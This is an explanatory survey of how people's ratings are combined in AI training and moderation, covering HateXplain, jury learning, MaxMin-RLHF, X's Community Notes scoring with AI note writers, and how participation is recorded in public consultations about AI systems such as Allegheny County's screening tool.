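Keeping everyone's ratings does little for a minority if the developer later averages them. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) reports this problem in HateXplain, a public dataset of about 20,000 online posts. Three crowdworkers labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and they disagreed on about half of the posts. In 43% of the contested posts in the test set, all three objected to the post but disagreed about whether it was hateful or only offensive.

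Careless reading probably does not explain most of these cases. The crowdworkers had also highlighted the words that led to their decisions. In 58% of the pairs who chose different labels for these posts, both people had highlighted at least half of all the words that either had highlighted. Some pairs highlighted exactly the same words. They seem to have noticed the same things but drawn the line between offence and hatred in different places. The study had three raters per post and no information about their backgrounds, so it cannot show whether culture or personal judgement explains the difference.

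The researchers trained three classifiers. One learned from majority labels. Another learned from proportional labels, in which a 2–1 split became 67% and 33%. The third had a separate output for each of the 106 crowdworkers who had labelled at least 50 posts.

| Result on the test posts | Majority labels | Proportional labels | One output per rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy where raters agreed | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
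| Accuracy where raters disagreed | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
| Accuracy on contested offensive posts | 45.4% | 46.2% | 24.5% |
| Contested posts on which the prediction matched a minority label | 29.1% | 30.8% | 30.7% |

The gap between agreed and contested posts was about 22 percentage points for the simpler classifiers and 28 for the one with a separate output for each rater. That classifier had learned individual raters' views, but the researchers averaged all 106 outputs to label a new post, so dissenters were outvoted during prediction instead of training. Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that averaging may have obscured minority views the classifier had learned.

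The low accuracy on contested posts is also hard to interpret. The researchers don't state which label counts as correct, but they appear to use the majority label. If so, when two crowdworkers call a post offensive and one calls it hateful, a classifier that labels it hateful is scored as wrong. The drop to 24.5% may partly reflect differences between the average of 106 people and the two who happened to form the majority on each post. The bottom row of the table, which barely changes, is a better guide to whether minority views survived.

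The separate outputs made the classifier less confident when it was wrong. On posts at the boundary between hateful and offensive, its wrong predictions had an average confidence of 50%, compared with 71% for the classifier trained on majority labels. A platform could send posts to a human moderator when the classifier's confidence is low.

Muhumuza and colleagues argue that the remedy has to come earlier, when people label the posts. They suggest a graded scale of harm and more raters from the communities that hateful posts attack. They warn that recruiting these raters would expose them to repeated abuse, so only people who actively choose the work should do it, with clear content warnings, appropriate pay and mental health support. However, they did not test a rule that gives chosen groups' ratings more weight, so their experiment does not rule out a later remedy.

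### Juries of simulated raters

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) presents a system that lets a practitioner, such as the moderator of an online forum, choose whose ratings count and in what proportion. The system learns from a dataset that records who gave each rating and what groups they belong to, and it predicts how each of those people would rate a new comment. The practitioner sets the makeup of a jury, for example six men and six women, divided evenly between white, Hispanic, Black and Asian American or Pacific Islander raters. The system draws people from the dataset who fit those seats, predicts their ratings and averages them. It repeats this with many juries of the same makeup and reports the median of their averages.

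The practitioner can see how each simulated juror voted and ask for the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the result. In the example of the ten raters, a jury of twelve with three seats for the objecting group would score the answer 2.75 and pass it. If one more of the twelve seats went to that group, the score would be exactly 3 and the jury would block the answer.

Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries for detecting toxic comments. Their juries had 2.9 times the proportion of people who were not white and 31.5 times the proportion of non-binary people found in a large existing dataset. These juries changed 14% of the classifications. The system's predictions of individual jurors' ratings were off by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for a standard classifier that predicts the same rating for everyone.

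The 14% shows that the choice of jury matters, but not that the new decisions were better. The jurors are only predictions of how people who once rated other comments would rate this one. They cannot discuss the case, and the people they stand for do not know how the system has used their views. Jury learning makes the weighting visible but leaves the choice of jury to the practitioner. A moderator who wanted to keep abusive comments online could pick a jury that tolerates them.

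Freedman applies a similar idea to chatbots. Each juror is a small personal reward model that mixes a few shared patterns of preference in different proportions. Once the shared patterns have been learned, a developer needs few comparisons to add a new person, and so can update the jury as opinions change. Each juror ranks several answers, and a voting rule combines the rankings to choose the one the chatbot gives. In a demonstration with simulated raters from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, the make-up of the jury and the voting rule each affected which answer won.

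Freedman mainly uses instant-runoff voting, which eliminates the least popular answer in each round and transfers its votes to those voters' next choices. This keeps near-copies of the same answer, which chatbots tend to produce, from splitting their supporters' votes. In a simple vote for the favourite, that split could let a less popular answer win.

### Protecting the worst-off group

A developer can also try to make the least satisfied group as satisfied as possible. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, replace the single reward model with one for each group and look for the chatbot that maximises

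the lowest average reward of any group − β × KL divergence from the reference model

The method does not require data on which group each rater belongs to. It begins with several reward models and assigns each rater to the one that best predicts that person's choices. It then retrains each reward model on the choices of its assigned raters, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. Each round of chatbot training then finds the group with the lowest reward and adjusts the chatbot to raise that group's reward.

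The researchers also prove that a single reward model cannot fit groups with different preferences. The minimum error for a group grows as its preferences become more distinctive and as its share of the raters shrinks. They illustrate this with two simulated groups of users whose choices they generated with GPT-4. When the groups were the same size, a single reward model predicted one group's choices correctly 70% of the time. When the other group was twice as large, accuracy for the smaller group fell to 49%, and when it was ten times as large, to 42%, which is worse than guessing. Accuracy for the larger group was between 72% and 73% in both unequal cases.

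Chakraborty and colleagues then compared chatbots trained in different ways on 50 test prompts, with GPT-4 as the judge. In one of three comparisons, the MaxMin chatbot's answers beat the original model's 57.5% of the time by one group's preferences and 60% by the other's. Answers from a chatbot trained on a single reward model with a ten-to-one majority won 55.1% and 45.1% of the time.

That contrast exaggerates the benefit, because MaxMin appears to have been trained on groups of equal size. The fairer comparison is with a single reward model also trained on equal groups, which scored 56% and 52%. MaxMin still did better, but the group that gained most gained 8 points here and only 2 or 3 points in the other two comparisons. GPT-4 also acted as both the raters and the judge, so Chakraborty and colleagues have not shown that real minorities would notice an improvement.

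Protecting the worst-off group requires comparing satisfaction across groups, which can't be done from ratings alone. A reward model is fitted only to differences between the scores of answers, so adding ten points to every score for one group would leave that group's predicted choices unchanged. But the group would then look better off than the others and lose its protection. The developer therefore has to decide what counts as equal satisfaction across groups.

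How a developer defines a group matters just as much. If the developer treats one person who dislikes every answer as a group, that person can dominate the training. If the developer uses only two large groups, a small minority may be outvoted within one of them. In the example of the ten raters, the rule blocks the answer whether three people object or only one does, provided the developer counts the objectors as a group.

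### More than one acceptable answer

All the rules so far are meant to produce one result. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue that choosing a single winner can misrepresent what people think, because they may find several answers acceptable. For example, one person may say Malaysia became independent in 1957, when Malaya gained independence, and another may say 1963, when Malaya joined Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia.

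In one study, 20 Malaysians from different ethnic groups judged answers to 107 prompts on subjects such as religion, language and work. Three people saw each prompt with three answers and could accept as many as they liked. For 79% of the prompts, at least two people accepted more than one answer. On a prompt about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, all three accepted an answer with practical advice, and two also accepted one that weighed moral principle against the risk to a career.

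Chance alone could produce a figure close to the 79%. Participants accepted 65% of all the answers they saw. If each acceptance were an independent draw with that probability, any given answer would have about a 72% chance of being accepted by at least two of the three people. About 80% of prompts would then have more than one such answer, even if nobody had a coherent point of view. Participants' written reasons are better evidence that the accepted answers reflected different outlooks, but the paper presents only a few examples.

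The study gives a stronger reason not to treat the winner as clearly the best. In 41% of the prompts, two or more answers tied for the most acceptances, so the winner depended on how the researchers broke the tie. The answer labelled A won 57 prompts, B won 36 and C won 14, although B received slightly more acceptances overall than A. That order would make sense if ties went to whichever answer was listed first.

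Chua and colleagues used a single-winner rule, which discards the runner-up. A reward model, which they did not train, would give the runner-up a slightly lower score, but RLHF can turn that small difference into near elimination. With β at 0.1 and two answers equally likely before RLHF, a reward difference of 0.5 makes the higher-scoring answer about 148 times more likely than the other.

If most people accept both answers, giving only one of them may do little harm. The loss is greater when each answer leaves out something that matters to a different group. In the Malaysian example, a chatbot could avoid that loss by giving both dates and explaining them. But raters can only choose such an answer if it is offered, and no rule for combining ratings can recover a preference that none of the available answers satisfies. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues,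 2026) reports a survey of 15,000 people in five countries, whose preferences varied much more than the responses of 21 language models did.

### Who deserves weight

Each rule rests on a view about who should have influence. Some also make assumptions about what a score means.

| Rule | Result for the ten raters | Who has weight |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Pass | Every rater equally, however strongly they feel; the smaller side has no effect on the result |
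| Mean | Pass | Every rater equally, but extreme scores count for more, which is fair only if people use the scale in the same way |
| One rater picked at random | 70% chance of passing | Every rater has the same chance of deciding alone |
| Full agreement | No label | Any rater can remove the answer from the data |
| Jury | Block, if the objectors have at least a third of the seats | Whoever the practitioner chooses |
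| Protecting the worst-off | Block | The least satisfied group, whatever its size |
| Set of acceptable answers | Depends on how many people must accept an answer | Anyone whose preferred answer enough others also accept |

The best way to combine ratings depends on why people disagree. If the question has a correct answer and raters make independent mistakes, a majority vote is a sensible way to cancel out the errors. If an answer harms some people and barely affects others, equal votes let the people it doesn't harm decide that it is acceptable. A jury, or a rule that protects the worst-off, fits that case better. Community Notes, the fact-checking feature on the social network X, instead looks for agreement across viewpoints.

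If people differ only in taste, a developer may not need to combine their ratings. Gârbacea argues that chatbots should learn each user's preferences within safety limits that apply to everyone, because training for an average user may suit nobody particularly well. Gârbacea cites Arrow's impossibility theorem, which shows that no method of combining rankings can satisfy all of a short list of reasonable conditions, but acknowledges that the theorem does not apply directly to RLHF. Personalisation also carries risks, such as filter bubbles and manipulation. It cannot settle decisions that must be the same for everyone, such as whether a forum removes a post, and somebody still has to set the safety limits.

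A developer can check how much its choice of rule matters without settling the philosophical argument. It can apply several rules to the same ratings and publish how many decisions change and which groups they affect, as Gordon and colleagues did when they reported that the moderators' juries changed 14% of classifications. To do this, it has to keep each person's ratings and some information about the person, as PRISM and DICES do, because majority labels alone don't show who was outvoted.

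## How Community Notes decides which AI-written notes are shown

Community Notes is the crowdsourced fact-checking programme of X, formerly Twitter. Volunteers write short notes that correct or add context to a post, and other volunteers rate how helpful each note is. If enough raters who usually disagree find a note helpful, X shows it to everyone under the post. X publishes the ratings and the code that combines them, so outsiders can rerun the code and see whose ratings mattered. The programme began in January 2021. By December 2025, about 1.3 million people had cast some 184 million ratings, according to *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues, 2026).

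Since September 2025, AI systems have also been able to write notes. X adopted the division of labour proposed in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025), in which people and AI systems both write notes but only people rate them. In Baum and Laux's terms, the raters together act as a gate, because no note can appear without their support.

### Who may rate and who may write

A contributor needs an X account at least six months old, a verified phone number and no recent rule violations. An X representative told Canada's parliament that the company admits applicants every week through a randomised process, according to openparliament.ca.

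New contributors can only rate notes. To write them, they have to raise a score called Rating Impact, which goes up when their rating matches a note's eventual verdict and down when it doesn't. When Twitter introduced this rule in 2022, contributors needed a score of five to write notes. OpenAI also screened raters for agreement, but with its researchers rather than a crowd.

AI writers face a different test. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who build Community Notes at SpaceXAI, describe it in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. X automatically checks an AI writer's 50 most recent notes for broken links, abuse, added opinion, and notes that don't address the post's claim. Of the 65 accounts that began the test, 32 later submitted notes to human raters, and 19 of those were still active.

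X then limits how much each AI writer can submit, based on its hit rate:

hit rate = (notes rated Helpful − notes rated Not Helpful) / all notes

An AI writer with a hit rate of 10% can submit 50 notes a day, and one with a hit rate of 20% can submit the maximum of 500. The main version of the hit rate excludes notes that have fewer than ten ratings and no verdict. AI writers choose from lists of posts that users have flagged by requesting a note or by asking X's chatbot Grok whether the post is true. Users' judgements therefore affect which posts AI writers check and how many notes they can submit.

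### The scoring model

Raters mark a note Helpful, Somewhat Helpful or Not Helpful, which the algorithm records as 1, 0.5 or 0. It then fits this model:

predicted rating = μ + h + i + f × g

- μ is the average level of all ratings.
- h is the rater's term, which is high for people who rate most notes generously.
- i is the note's term, which reflects how helpful people find the note whatever their viewpoint.
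- f and g are the viewpoint scores of the rater and the note. Their product is positive if the two are on the same side and negative if they are on opposite sides.

The algorithm estimates raters' viewpoints only from their ratings. It chooses the values that best reproduce those ratings, so people who judge the same notes alike get similar viewpoint scores. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, refitted the model to 212.9 million ratings and found that the biggest divide was between left and right.

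Whether a note is shown depends mainly on i. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the published threshold as 0.40. A note below −0.05 counts as Not Helpful, and a note between the two values stays in Needs More Ratings, a category only contributors can see. The full system adds other conditions, including a limit of 0.5 on the size of g (Andreou and Sirivianos) and a higher threshold for notes that a surprising number of raters call incorrect (X, *Update ranking-notes.md*, 2025). According to X, a note that passes still waits at least 30 minutes while more ratings come in.

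### Eighty ratings from one side, or forty from each

Suppose 80 people with a viewpoint score of 1 all rate a note Helpful. If μ is 0.5 and the raters are neither generous nor harsh, their ratings are 0.5 higher than μ and h alone predict, so the model has to fit i + g ≈ 0.5.

These ratings cannot show whether the note is good or merely suits one side, because every way of dividing the 0.5 between i and g fits them equally well. The algorithm settles the matter by penalising large values. Andreou and Sirivianos follow X's code in giving i a penalty weight of 0.15 and g a weight of 0.03. The lowest value of 0.15i² + 0.03g² comes when g is five times i, so

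i ≈ 0.5 / 6 ≈ 0.08 and g ≈ 0.42

The note scores well below 0.40. If 40 of the Helpful ratings instead came from people with a viewpoint score of 1 and 40 from people with a score of −1, i + g would have to be about 0.5 to fit one side's ratings, and i − g would have to be about 0.5 to fit the other's. Both are possible only if i is about 0.5 and g is about 0. X would then show the note if it met the other conditions.

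| Ratings | i | g | Above 0.40? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 Helpful from one side | 0.08 | 0.42 | No |
| 40 Helpful from each side | 0.50 | 0 | Yes |
| 80 Helpful from one side, 40 Not Helpful from the other | 0 | 0.50 | No |
| 38 Helpful and 2 Not Helpful from each side | 0.45 | 0 | Yes |

(The example keeps the raters' viewpoint scores fixed, whereas the real algorithm estimates all the values together.)

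A majority vote would pass all four notes. Under X's rule, a note with 80 supporters on one side and 40 opponents on the other fails, and another thousand supporters from the same side would not change that. People often like a note because it embarrasses their opponents, so support from raters who would normally dislike such a note is better evidence that it is useful. The rule also protects the smaller political side, which majority voting does not. But i measures how widely a note appeals to people, and the algorithm has no independent record of the facts to compare it with.

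### From 240,000 drafts to 3,600 notes

Most notes never appear. Social Media Lab's *About the NoteTracker Dashboard* reports that 10.9% are visible. DiResta (2026), in *Briefing*, reports that 88% of notes remain in Needs More Ratings, and that this share has barely changed in three years. Many of them have too few ratings to be shown. Miller and colleagues found that a note needs about ten, and that 54% of undecided notes had fewer.

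X itself runs the largest AI writer, Community Writer. In June 2026 it drafted notes in about 240,000 cases, submitted about 40,000 and had about 3,600 shown, according to totals added up from results published by Miller and colleagues. X's models therefore discarded about five in six drafts before any volunteer saw them. These models learn from earlier ratings which notes people are likely to find helpful, so for most drafts a prediction replaces the volunteers' judgement. This spares volunteers many poor notes, but it could also remove notes that people would have unexpectedly found helpful.

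Another model monitors the ratings as they arrive and withdraws notes that look likely to fail. It can withdraw a note after three ratings if its confidence is high enough.

The Community Writer's remaining notes were about one and a half times as likely to be shown as everyone else's in June, when it produced 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those shown. It used only 22% of all ratings. Some of its advantage comes from the choice of posts, since people can write notes on obscure posts that few raters see. When Miller and colleagues compared only notes with enough ratings or a final outcome, the Community Writer still had the highest success rate.

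Other evaluations are less favorable. DiResta calculates that about 9% of the Community Writer's notes succeed when deleted notes are counted. That rate matches other leading AI writers' but is lower than some of the most prolific human writers'. Columbia Journalism Review found that raters who reached a verdict judged AI-written notes helpful about as often as human ones. R Street Institute's *AI Note Writers Outperform Humans on X's Community Notes Platform* reports that raters' most common complaint about AI-written notes is that the post did not need one. R Street researcher Spence Purnell attributes this to AI writers flagging posts that make no factual claim.

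AI writers compete with people, but they have also added to the supply of notes. Miller and colleagues report that the number of notes shown each day grew by 86% in the year after X admitted AI writers. Of the posts that displayed a note, 42% had no note proposed by a person. The team infers that people saw the AI-written note and felt no need to write another, but some of those posts might never have attracted a human writer.

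### Delay and the spread of posts

When notes are shown, they reduce the spread of misleading posts. Miller and colleagues cite Slaughter and colleagues, who found that reposts fell by 46% after a note was attached, and Chuai and colleagues, who found that notes reduced spread by 62% on average. Chuai and colleagues also found that a note roughly doubled the odds that the author would delete the post.

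According to research that Alimohammadi and colleagues describe, a note attached to a post within 12 hours cuts reposts by about half, but one attached after about 48 hours cuts them by less than 10%. Nudo and colleagues cite an average delay of more than 24 hours. *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025) reports that X began piloting a new way of scoring notes in November 2025, after public criticism of these delays.

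AI writers can shorten part of the wait. When the Community Writer and another writer both proposed a note on the same post in June, the Community Writer's surviving note came first 60% of the time. But the Community Writer still has to wait for users to flag a post and for volunteers to rate its note. A typical post was three hours old when it entered the largest list available to AI writers, and ten hours old when it entered the smallest, which contains the posts most in demand. AI-written notes probably have similar effects on spread if they appear equally early, but the studies of spread did not test this because they cover notes from before AI writers joined.

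### Disagreements beyond left and right

The algorithm balances opinion only across the divide it has learned. Suppose a note misdescribes a small religious group, and four of its 80 raters belong to that group, two on the political left and two on the right. All four rate the note Not Helpful and everyone else rates it Helpful. The note still passes, because i is still 0.45 (last row of the table). Among people on the same side of that divide, the rule works much like an average, so a small group can be outvoted for the same reasons as before.

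Andreou and Sirivianos looked for further divides by giving each rater and note a second viewpoint score. The second score improved the model's predictions of ratings it had not been trained on, but a third added little. They interpret the second divide as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets. Two people with the same politics may differ sharply in how much they trust these institutions, but the algorithm gives a note no credit for persuading both.

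Among heavily rated notes that barely divided left from right, X had published 71.5% of those that also caused little disagreement on the second divide and 11.7% of those that caused the most.

That gap does not prove that the algorithm treats the second group of notes unfairly. Those notes had low values of i even in the model with two divides, some may have been less helpful, and a rule that required agreement across both divides might reject them too. The stronger criticism is that X's model records them as unpopular and loses the information that people at one end of the second divide supported them.

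X says in its documentation, as quoted by Andreou and Sirivianos, that it uses one viewpoint score "to avoid overfitting", since a more complicated model might fit random patterns in the ratings. It expects to add more scores as the data grow. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, also defend a single score. They point out that a typical rater has seen fewer than 1% of notes, and that one dimension explains more than 83% of the variation in votes in the US Congress. Andreou and Sirivianos's predictions weaken the case for a single score, because overfitting would make predictions of unseen ratings worse.

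Small language communities face a simpler problem, a shortage of raters. X published 7.76% of notes in Greek, compared with 10.85% overall. After Andreou and Sirivianos adjusted for the number of ratings per note, the Greek figure rose to 11.68%, and only Hindi remained below the overall rate. More AI-written notes in Greek would not help much unless more Greek speakers rated them.

### Accurate notes that divide raters

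In June 2026, posts on X falsely claimed that Spencer Pratt, a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles, had received none of the 24,000 votes in a late ballot update. *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* (DiResta, 2026) reports that contributors proposed fifty notes to correct the claim, but none appeared because raters could not agree. Requiring agreement effectively lets one side veto a correction, and that side may be the one that believes the rumour.

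DiResta has supported Community Notes since 2022 and thinks a correction from the crowd can reach people who distrust officials and professional fact-checkers. A rule that let one side publish its corrections alone might lose those people's trust. But better AI writing cannot settle a disagreement about whom to believe. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) describes building an AI that writes notes on election rumours and finding that accuracy and neutral wording often aren't enough to get a note shown.

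The Rating Impact score may make such disagreements harder to see. Alimohammadi and colleagues compared ratings before and after its introduction in September 2022. The share of raters on the smaller side of the main divide fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and those who remained moved closer to the centre. These raters also shifted away from controversial notes by 7.5 percentage points relative to other raters. Both changes could mean that raters were avoiding ratings that might lower their score. But X also relaxed its definition of a helpful note around the same time, and the researchers acknowledge that their comparison of controversial topics does not establish the cause.

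### People who rate now and then

Nudo and colleagues found that about 20% of raters cast 80% of the ratings, and that the most active raters were more politically polarised than the rest. When they reran X's algorithm without some of these active raters, the set of notes shown changed substantially. In many cases the result depended on a few dozen users. Removing heavy users also removes many ratings, so some notes may have disappeared because they had too few ratings rather than because the balance of opinion had shifted.

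Occasional raters have little influence mainly because others rate so much more. The formula does not discount their ratings for lack of experience. Goyal and colleagues explain that the algorithm treats newcomers as politically neutral until it has enough ratings to place them, and that support from neutral raters can be especially useful to a note. X's main model also runs a second round of scoring that keeps only raters with a record of identifying notes that both sides found helpful.

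Two proposed reforms would change how much influence each rater has. Goyal and colleagues would give more influence to people whose ratings, after adjusting for viewpoint, track the estimated quality of notes. In tests on popular notes, their method needed 26–40% fewer ratings to match the current method's accuracy. Alimohammadi and colleagues would instead favour people whose ratings are predictable given their viewpoint, so that a consistent dissenter keeps their influence. Both methods need a record of past ratings, which occasional raters build up slowly.

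### X as a writer of notes

X tells users that notes do not represent its viewpoint and that its teams cannot edit them. Yet by September 2026, its six Community Writer accounts produced more than 90% of AI-written notes and 55% of all notes shown. DiResta argues that X has taken back much of the power it gave users.

In a paper published two weeks before DiResta made this argument, Miller and colleagues maintain that people remain the "ultimate authority" because their ratings decide which notes appear. They add that the Community Writer follows the same admission rules and quotas as its competitors, uses the same public interface, and runs on code that anyone can copy. Keith Coleman, X's vice-president of product, told the news site Indicator that people clearly value notes from AI.

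The ratings limit X's power, since X cannot publish a note that raters reject. But raters can only choose among the notes that someone proposes, and X can afford to propose far more than anyone else. DiResta points out that outsiders must pay for Grok and for access to X's posts, while X's engineers can use both for free. The rules that apply to everyone can also favour established writers. For example, an AI writer can see ratings in real time, grouped by the raters' viewpoint, only if its Helpful notes have outnumbered its Not Helpful ones by at least 100 in the past 90 days.

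## What public consultations record and leave out

Like raters on Community Notes, people consulted about AI systems can usually respond only to what someone else presents to them. The organiser chooses the questions and seldom asks whether to have the system at all.

In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023), Delgado, Madaio and colleagues tried to measure how much say participants get. They collected 80 research papers whose authors reported using participatory methods to design an AI system, and interviewed 12 people who had worked on those projects. All 80 projects let participants influence the user interface, such as how the system explains its output. Only eight let them influence the model, for instance which data it uses or how high a score must be to trigger an action. Eight aimed to let them shape the system's scope and purpose, and none let them rule out AI.

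The zero partly reflects how the team searched, since a project whose participants had rejected AI would have produced no AI system for a paper to describe. The other figures don't have that problem. Project leaders picked the participants in 74 of the 80 projects. Only 18 projects worked with the same participants more than once, and none asked participants early on what role they wanted. One interviewee said, "when I say participatory, I mean two hours", and argued that this was still better than nothing.

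### Stand-ins for the people affected

Some of these projects relied on proxy participation. In one, actors trained to play patients helped design a health counselling bot. In another, teachers played children to help the team work out how a robot should behave. Other teams put user research specialists between the participants and the engineers. One researcher on such a project "hardly got to talk to them at all".

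A few teams trained a model on participants' choices and let it vote as their proxy, much as the simulated jurors in Gordon and colleagues' system do. A researcher who built such a model for allocating resources noticed that participants' priorities changed during the exercise. Someone might start by wanting resources close to home and end up caring about poverty rates elsewhere. A model trained on the early answers would have kept voting for priorities the participant no longer held.

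Proxies are sometimes the best option. Small children cannot help design a child welfare tool. Their parents may be afraid to criticise an agency that can take their children away, while an advocate can speak more freely. But Delgado and colleagues' interviewees mostly attributed their choices about whom to involve to time, money and access. One admitted starting with "the people we could easily contact", which left out the people the project was mainly meant to benefit.

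### An atlas of 131 projects

*Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) is more encouraging. Mushkani's online atlas describes 131 projects in which affected people, their representatives or frontline workers had a documented way to influence decisions about an AI system. Many projects involved people at more than one stage.

| Stage | Projects with documented participation | Share of the 131 |
|---|---|---|
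| Problem formulation (deciding what the system is for) | 85 | 65% |
| Governance | 72 | 55% |
| Evaluation | 57 | 44% |
| Data collection | 37 | 28% |
| Deployment | 33 | 25% |
| Design | 24 | 18% |
| Model training | 16 | 12% |
| Model development | 9 | 7% |

In both the atlas and the survey, participants were rarely involved with the model itself. They helped to shape its purpose in 65% of the atlas's projects but only 10% of the survey's.

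Much of that difference probably comes from how the two collections were compiled. Delgado and colleagues took any paper whose researchers reported participatory methods, however slight. Mushkani left out projects that only tested a product on users or collected their data, and kept those with a documented way for participants to have influence. Most of the many thousands of paid raters who help train chatbots would therefore not qualify. Only six of the 131 projects count as public consultations, but that figure reflects the entry rule more than how often governments consult people.

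Mushkani warns against reading the atlas as a census. Mushkani added cases to an earlier collection of 95 projects, choosing them partly to cover more kinds of governance, which must have raised the governance figure. Mushkani searched mainly in English and German, and a local scheme that nobody described online in one of the languages searched would probably be missing. The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Kenya account for 71 of the projects. The evidence for 25 projects has the lowest of three quality grades.

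The stage at which people took part also doesn't show how much influence they had. A community may discuss a system's purpose at length, and the agency may still go ahead as planned. A researcher would normally check the agency's records to see what influence people had, but those records may leave out some of what they said.

### The legibility trap

Pandey and Saxena (2026) argue in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* that records of public consultations systematically leave things out, a problem they call the legibility trap. They borrow the idea of legibility from the political scientist James Scott, who described how states simplify people and places into standard categories in order to administer them.

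An agency that has to show it consulted the public records things like the number of meetings, the groups it invited and the themes that came up. It chooses these categories before anyone has spoken. A question about who can see the data fits them more easily than the demand "Do not build this" or the complaint that a system treats being poor as a sign of bad parenting, neither of which has a place in the record. The agency can then truthfully report that it listened while leaving out the objections that would have constrained it most. This can happen without bad faith, and Pandey and Saxena think that kinder facilitators or more detailed records would not help.

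Arnstein had a similar worry in 1969, writing that participation without power lets officials claim that "all sides were considered" (quoted in *Power to the People?*). Pandey and Saxena explain how that claim comes to look true on paper.

They tested the idea on 22 documents about three public systems: eight on the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, seven on police facial recognition in Detroit, and seven on surveillance technology in Oakland, California, where the law gives a citizens' commission a formal role. The documents include contracts, evaluations, ordinances and meeting records. Pandey and Saxena coded each one for five things:

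- whether community members speak in their own words, in paraphrase, as a statistic or not at all;
- what the document calls their contribution, such as "feedback" or "opposition";
- how officials justify the decision;
- where in the document community views appear;
- what people said elsewhere that the official document omits.

Pandey developed the codes on the first ten documents and applied them to the rest. Saxena separately coded all 22, and the two settled their differences by discussion. They did not publish a measure of how often they had agreed. This omission matters most for the codes that record what a document left out, because coders have to decide what it should have contained. They acknowledge that future work needs explicit rules for that decision.

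### Six meetings in Allegheny County

Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019) lists six meetings in answer to a question about whether the local community took part in the decision to use the screening tool. The first three, early in the project, were with "key external stakeholders and funders". The county then held three open meetings and invited more than 30 groups, including the courts and the American Civil Liberties Union, to discuss the work so far, the timetable and the results. That agenda is better suited to discussing a project already under way than to deciding whether to have one.

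Pandey and Saxena point out that the county is the one acting in this account. It prioritised engagement, sought input and held meetings, but the passage includes nothing that anyone said. They also argue that the county let professionals stand in for the community. The stakeholders they find in the records are agency staff, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge. Families whose data the tool scores do not appear as participants in any of the documents.

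Their evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The list of professionals comes from Hornby Zeller Associates' *Allegheny County Predictive Risk Modeling Tool Implementation* (2018), an evaluation that the county commissioned. The list covers the dozen people whom the evaluators interviewed after the tool's launch, not those who attended the meetings, and half of the interviewees worked in the county's child welfare office. The evaluators also report that the meetings involved "consumer groups", which in American social services usually means people who use the services or organisations that represent them. Some parents may have attended, though nobody recorded what they said.

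Pandey and Saxena's summary also lists data security and technical validation as topics the county's records kept. The evaluators did record questions about privacy, and the presenters' answer that the tool only used data the county already had. But they also recorded concerns that the tool might preserve or worsen racial and socioeconomic disparities, and the presenters' reply that it should ideally make decisions more consistent and leave less room for staff's implicit biases. So the record includes a fairly serious criticism, but only as a topic that came up. The evaluation does not identify who raised it, how many people shared it, or whether any of them wanted the county to stop.

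The interviewees who praised the process were not well placed to judge it on behalf of families. One was a judge who supported the tool but admitted not knowing enough to examine the algorithm. Another worked for a foundation that the county had approached for funding. A third complained that the county's presentation had not changed in two years, which suggests that the county informed people at the meetings more than it learned from them.

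### What families and staff said in workshops

Researchers have also run workshops where people could criticise predictive tools more freely. *Toward Algorithmic Accountability in Public Services* (Brown, Chouldechova and colleagues, 2019) describes sessions in the United States with 83 people, including families involved in the child welfare system, agency staff and service providers. Participants who distrusted the existing system were uncomfortable with adding an algorithm to it. The researchers suggested greater transparency and better communication, which might make people more comfortable with a tool but would not address an objection to the agency itself.

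*Affected Community Perspectives on Algorithmic Decision-Making in Child Welfare Services*, a set of slides about this research (Chouldechova, 2020), reports that participants approved of offering young mothers support such as home visits. But they felt it was a threat to tell a mother that women like her had a one in five chance of losing their child, and they wholly opposed mentioning a statistical tool when offering help.

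Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein, who helped develop Allegheny's tool, were on Brown's team. If anything, that makes the team's negative findings more credible.

In *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare*, Stapleton (2022) asked whether agencies should use predictive tools at all. Seven workshops brought together 35 people who had experienced the child welfare system or worked in it. They worried that these tools would continue or worsen the system's existing problems. Some of their proposals used data to support families instead, and others used little or no technology. People would have no obvious opportunity to suggest such alternatives at a meeting about a tool's timetable and results.

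Both sets of workshops included professionals, so their findings do not reflect only families' views, and people who volunteer for a workshop may be more critical than most. The workshops also took place after Allegheny launched its tool in 2016. This is a problem for Pandey and Saxena, who use Brown and colleagues' workshops to identify what the county's records omit. They intended to include one community-produced document for each case, but none of the eight documents they list for Allegheny was produced by the community. They therefore show that the county's later publications did not address an objection families were raising by 2018, but not that anyone raised it at the county's own meetings and that officials then left it out.

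Minutes could settle the question. Beryl Lipton requested them from Allegheny County under Pennsylvania's public records law, in a request published as *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, and the county sent a large batch of files. Pandey and Saxena's list of documents includes no minutes from Allegheny.

### Changes the county attributes to consultation

The Allegheny County Department of Human Services says that feedback from the meetings "has influenced the project throughout its development", but does not give an example. It is much more specific about other influences, crediting the improvements in its 2018 rebuild of the model to formal evaluations and lessons from using the tool. The rebuilt model no longer predicts whether someone will report a family again.

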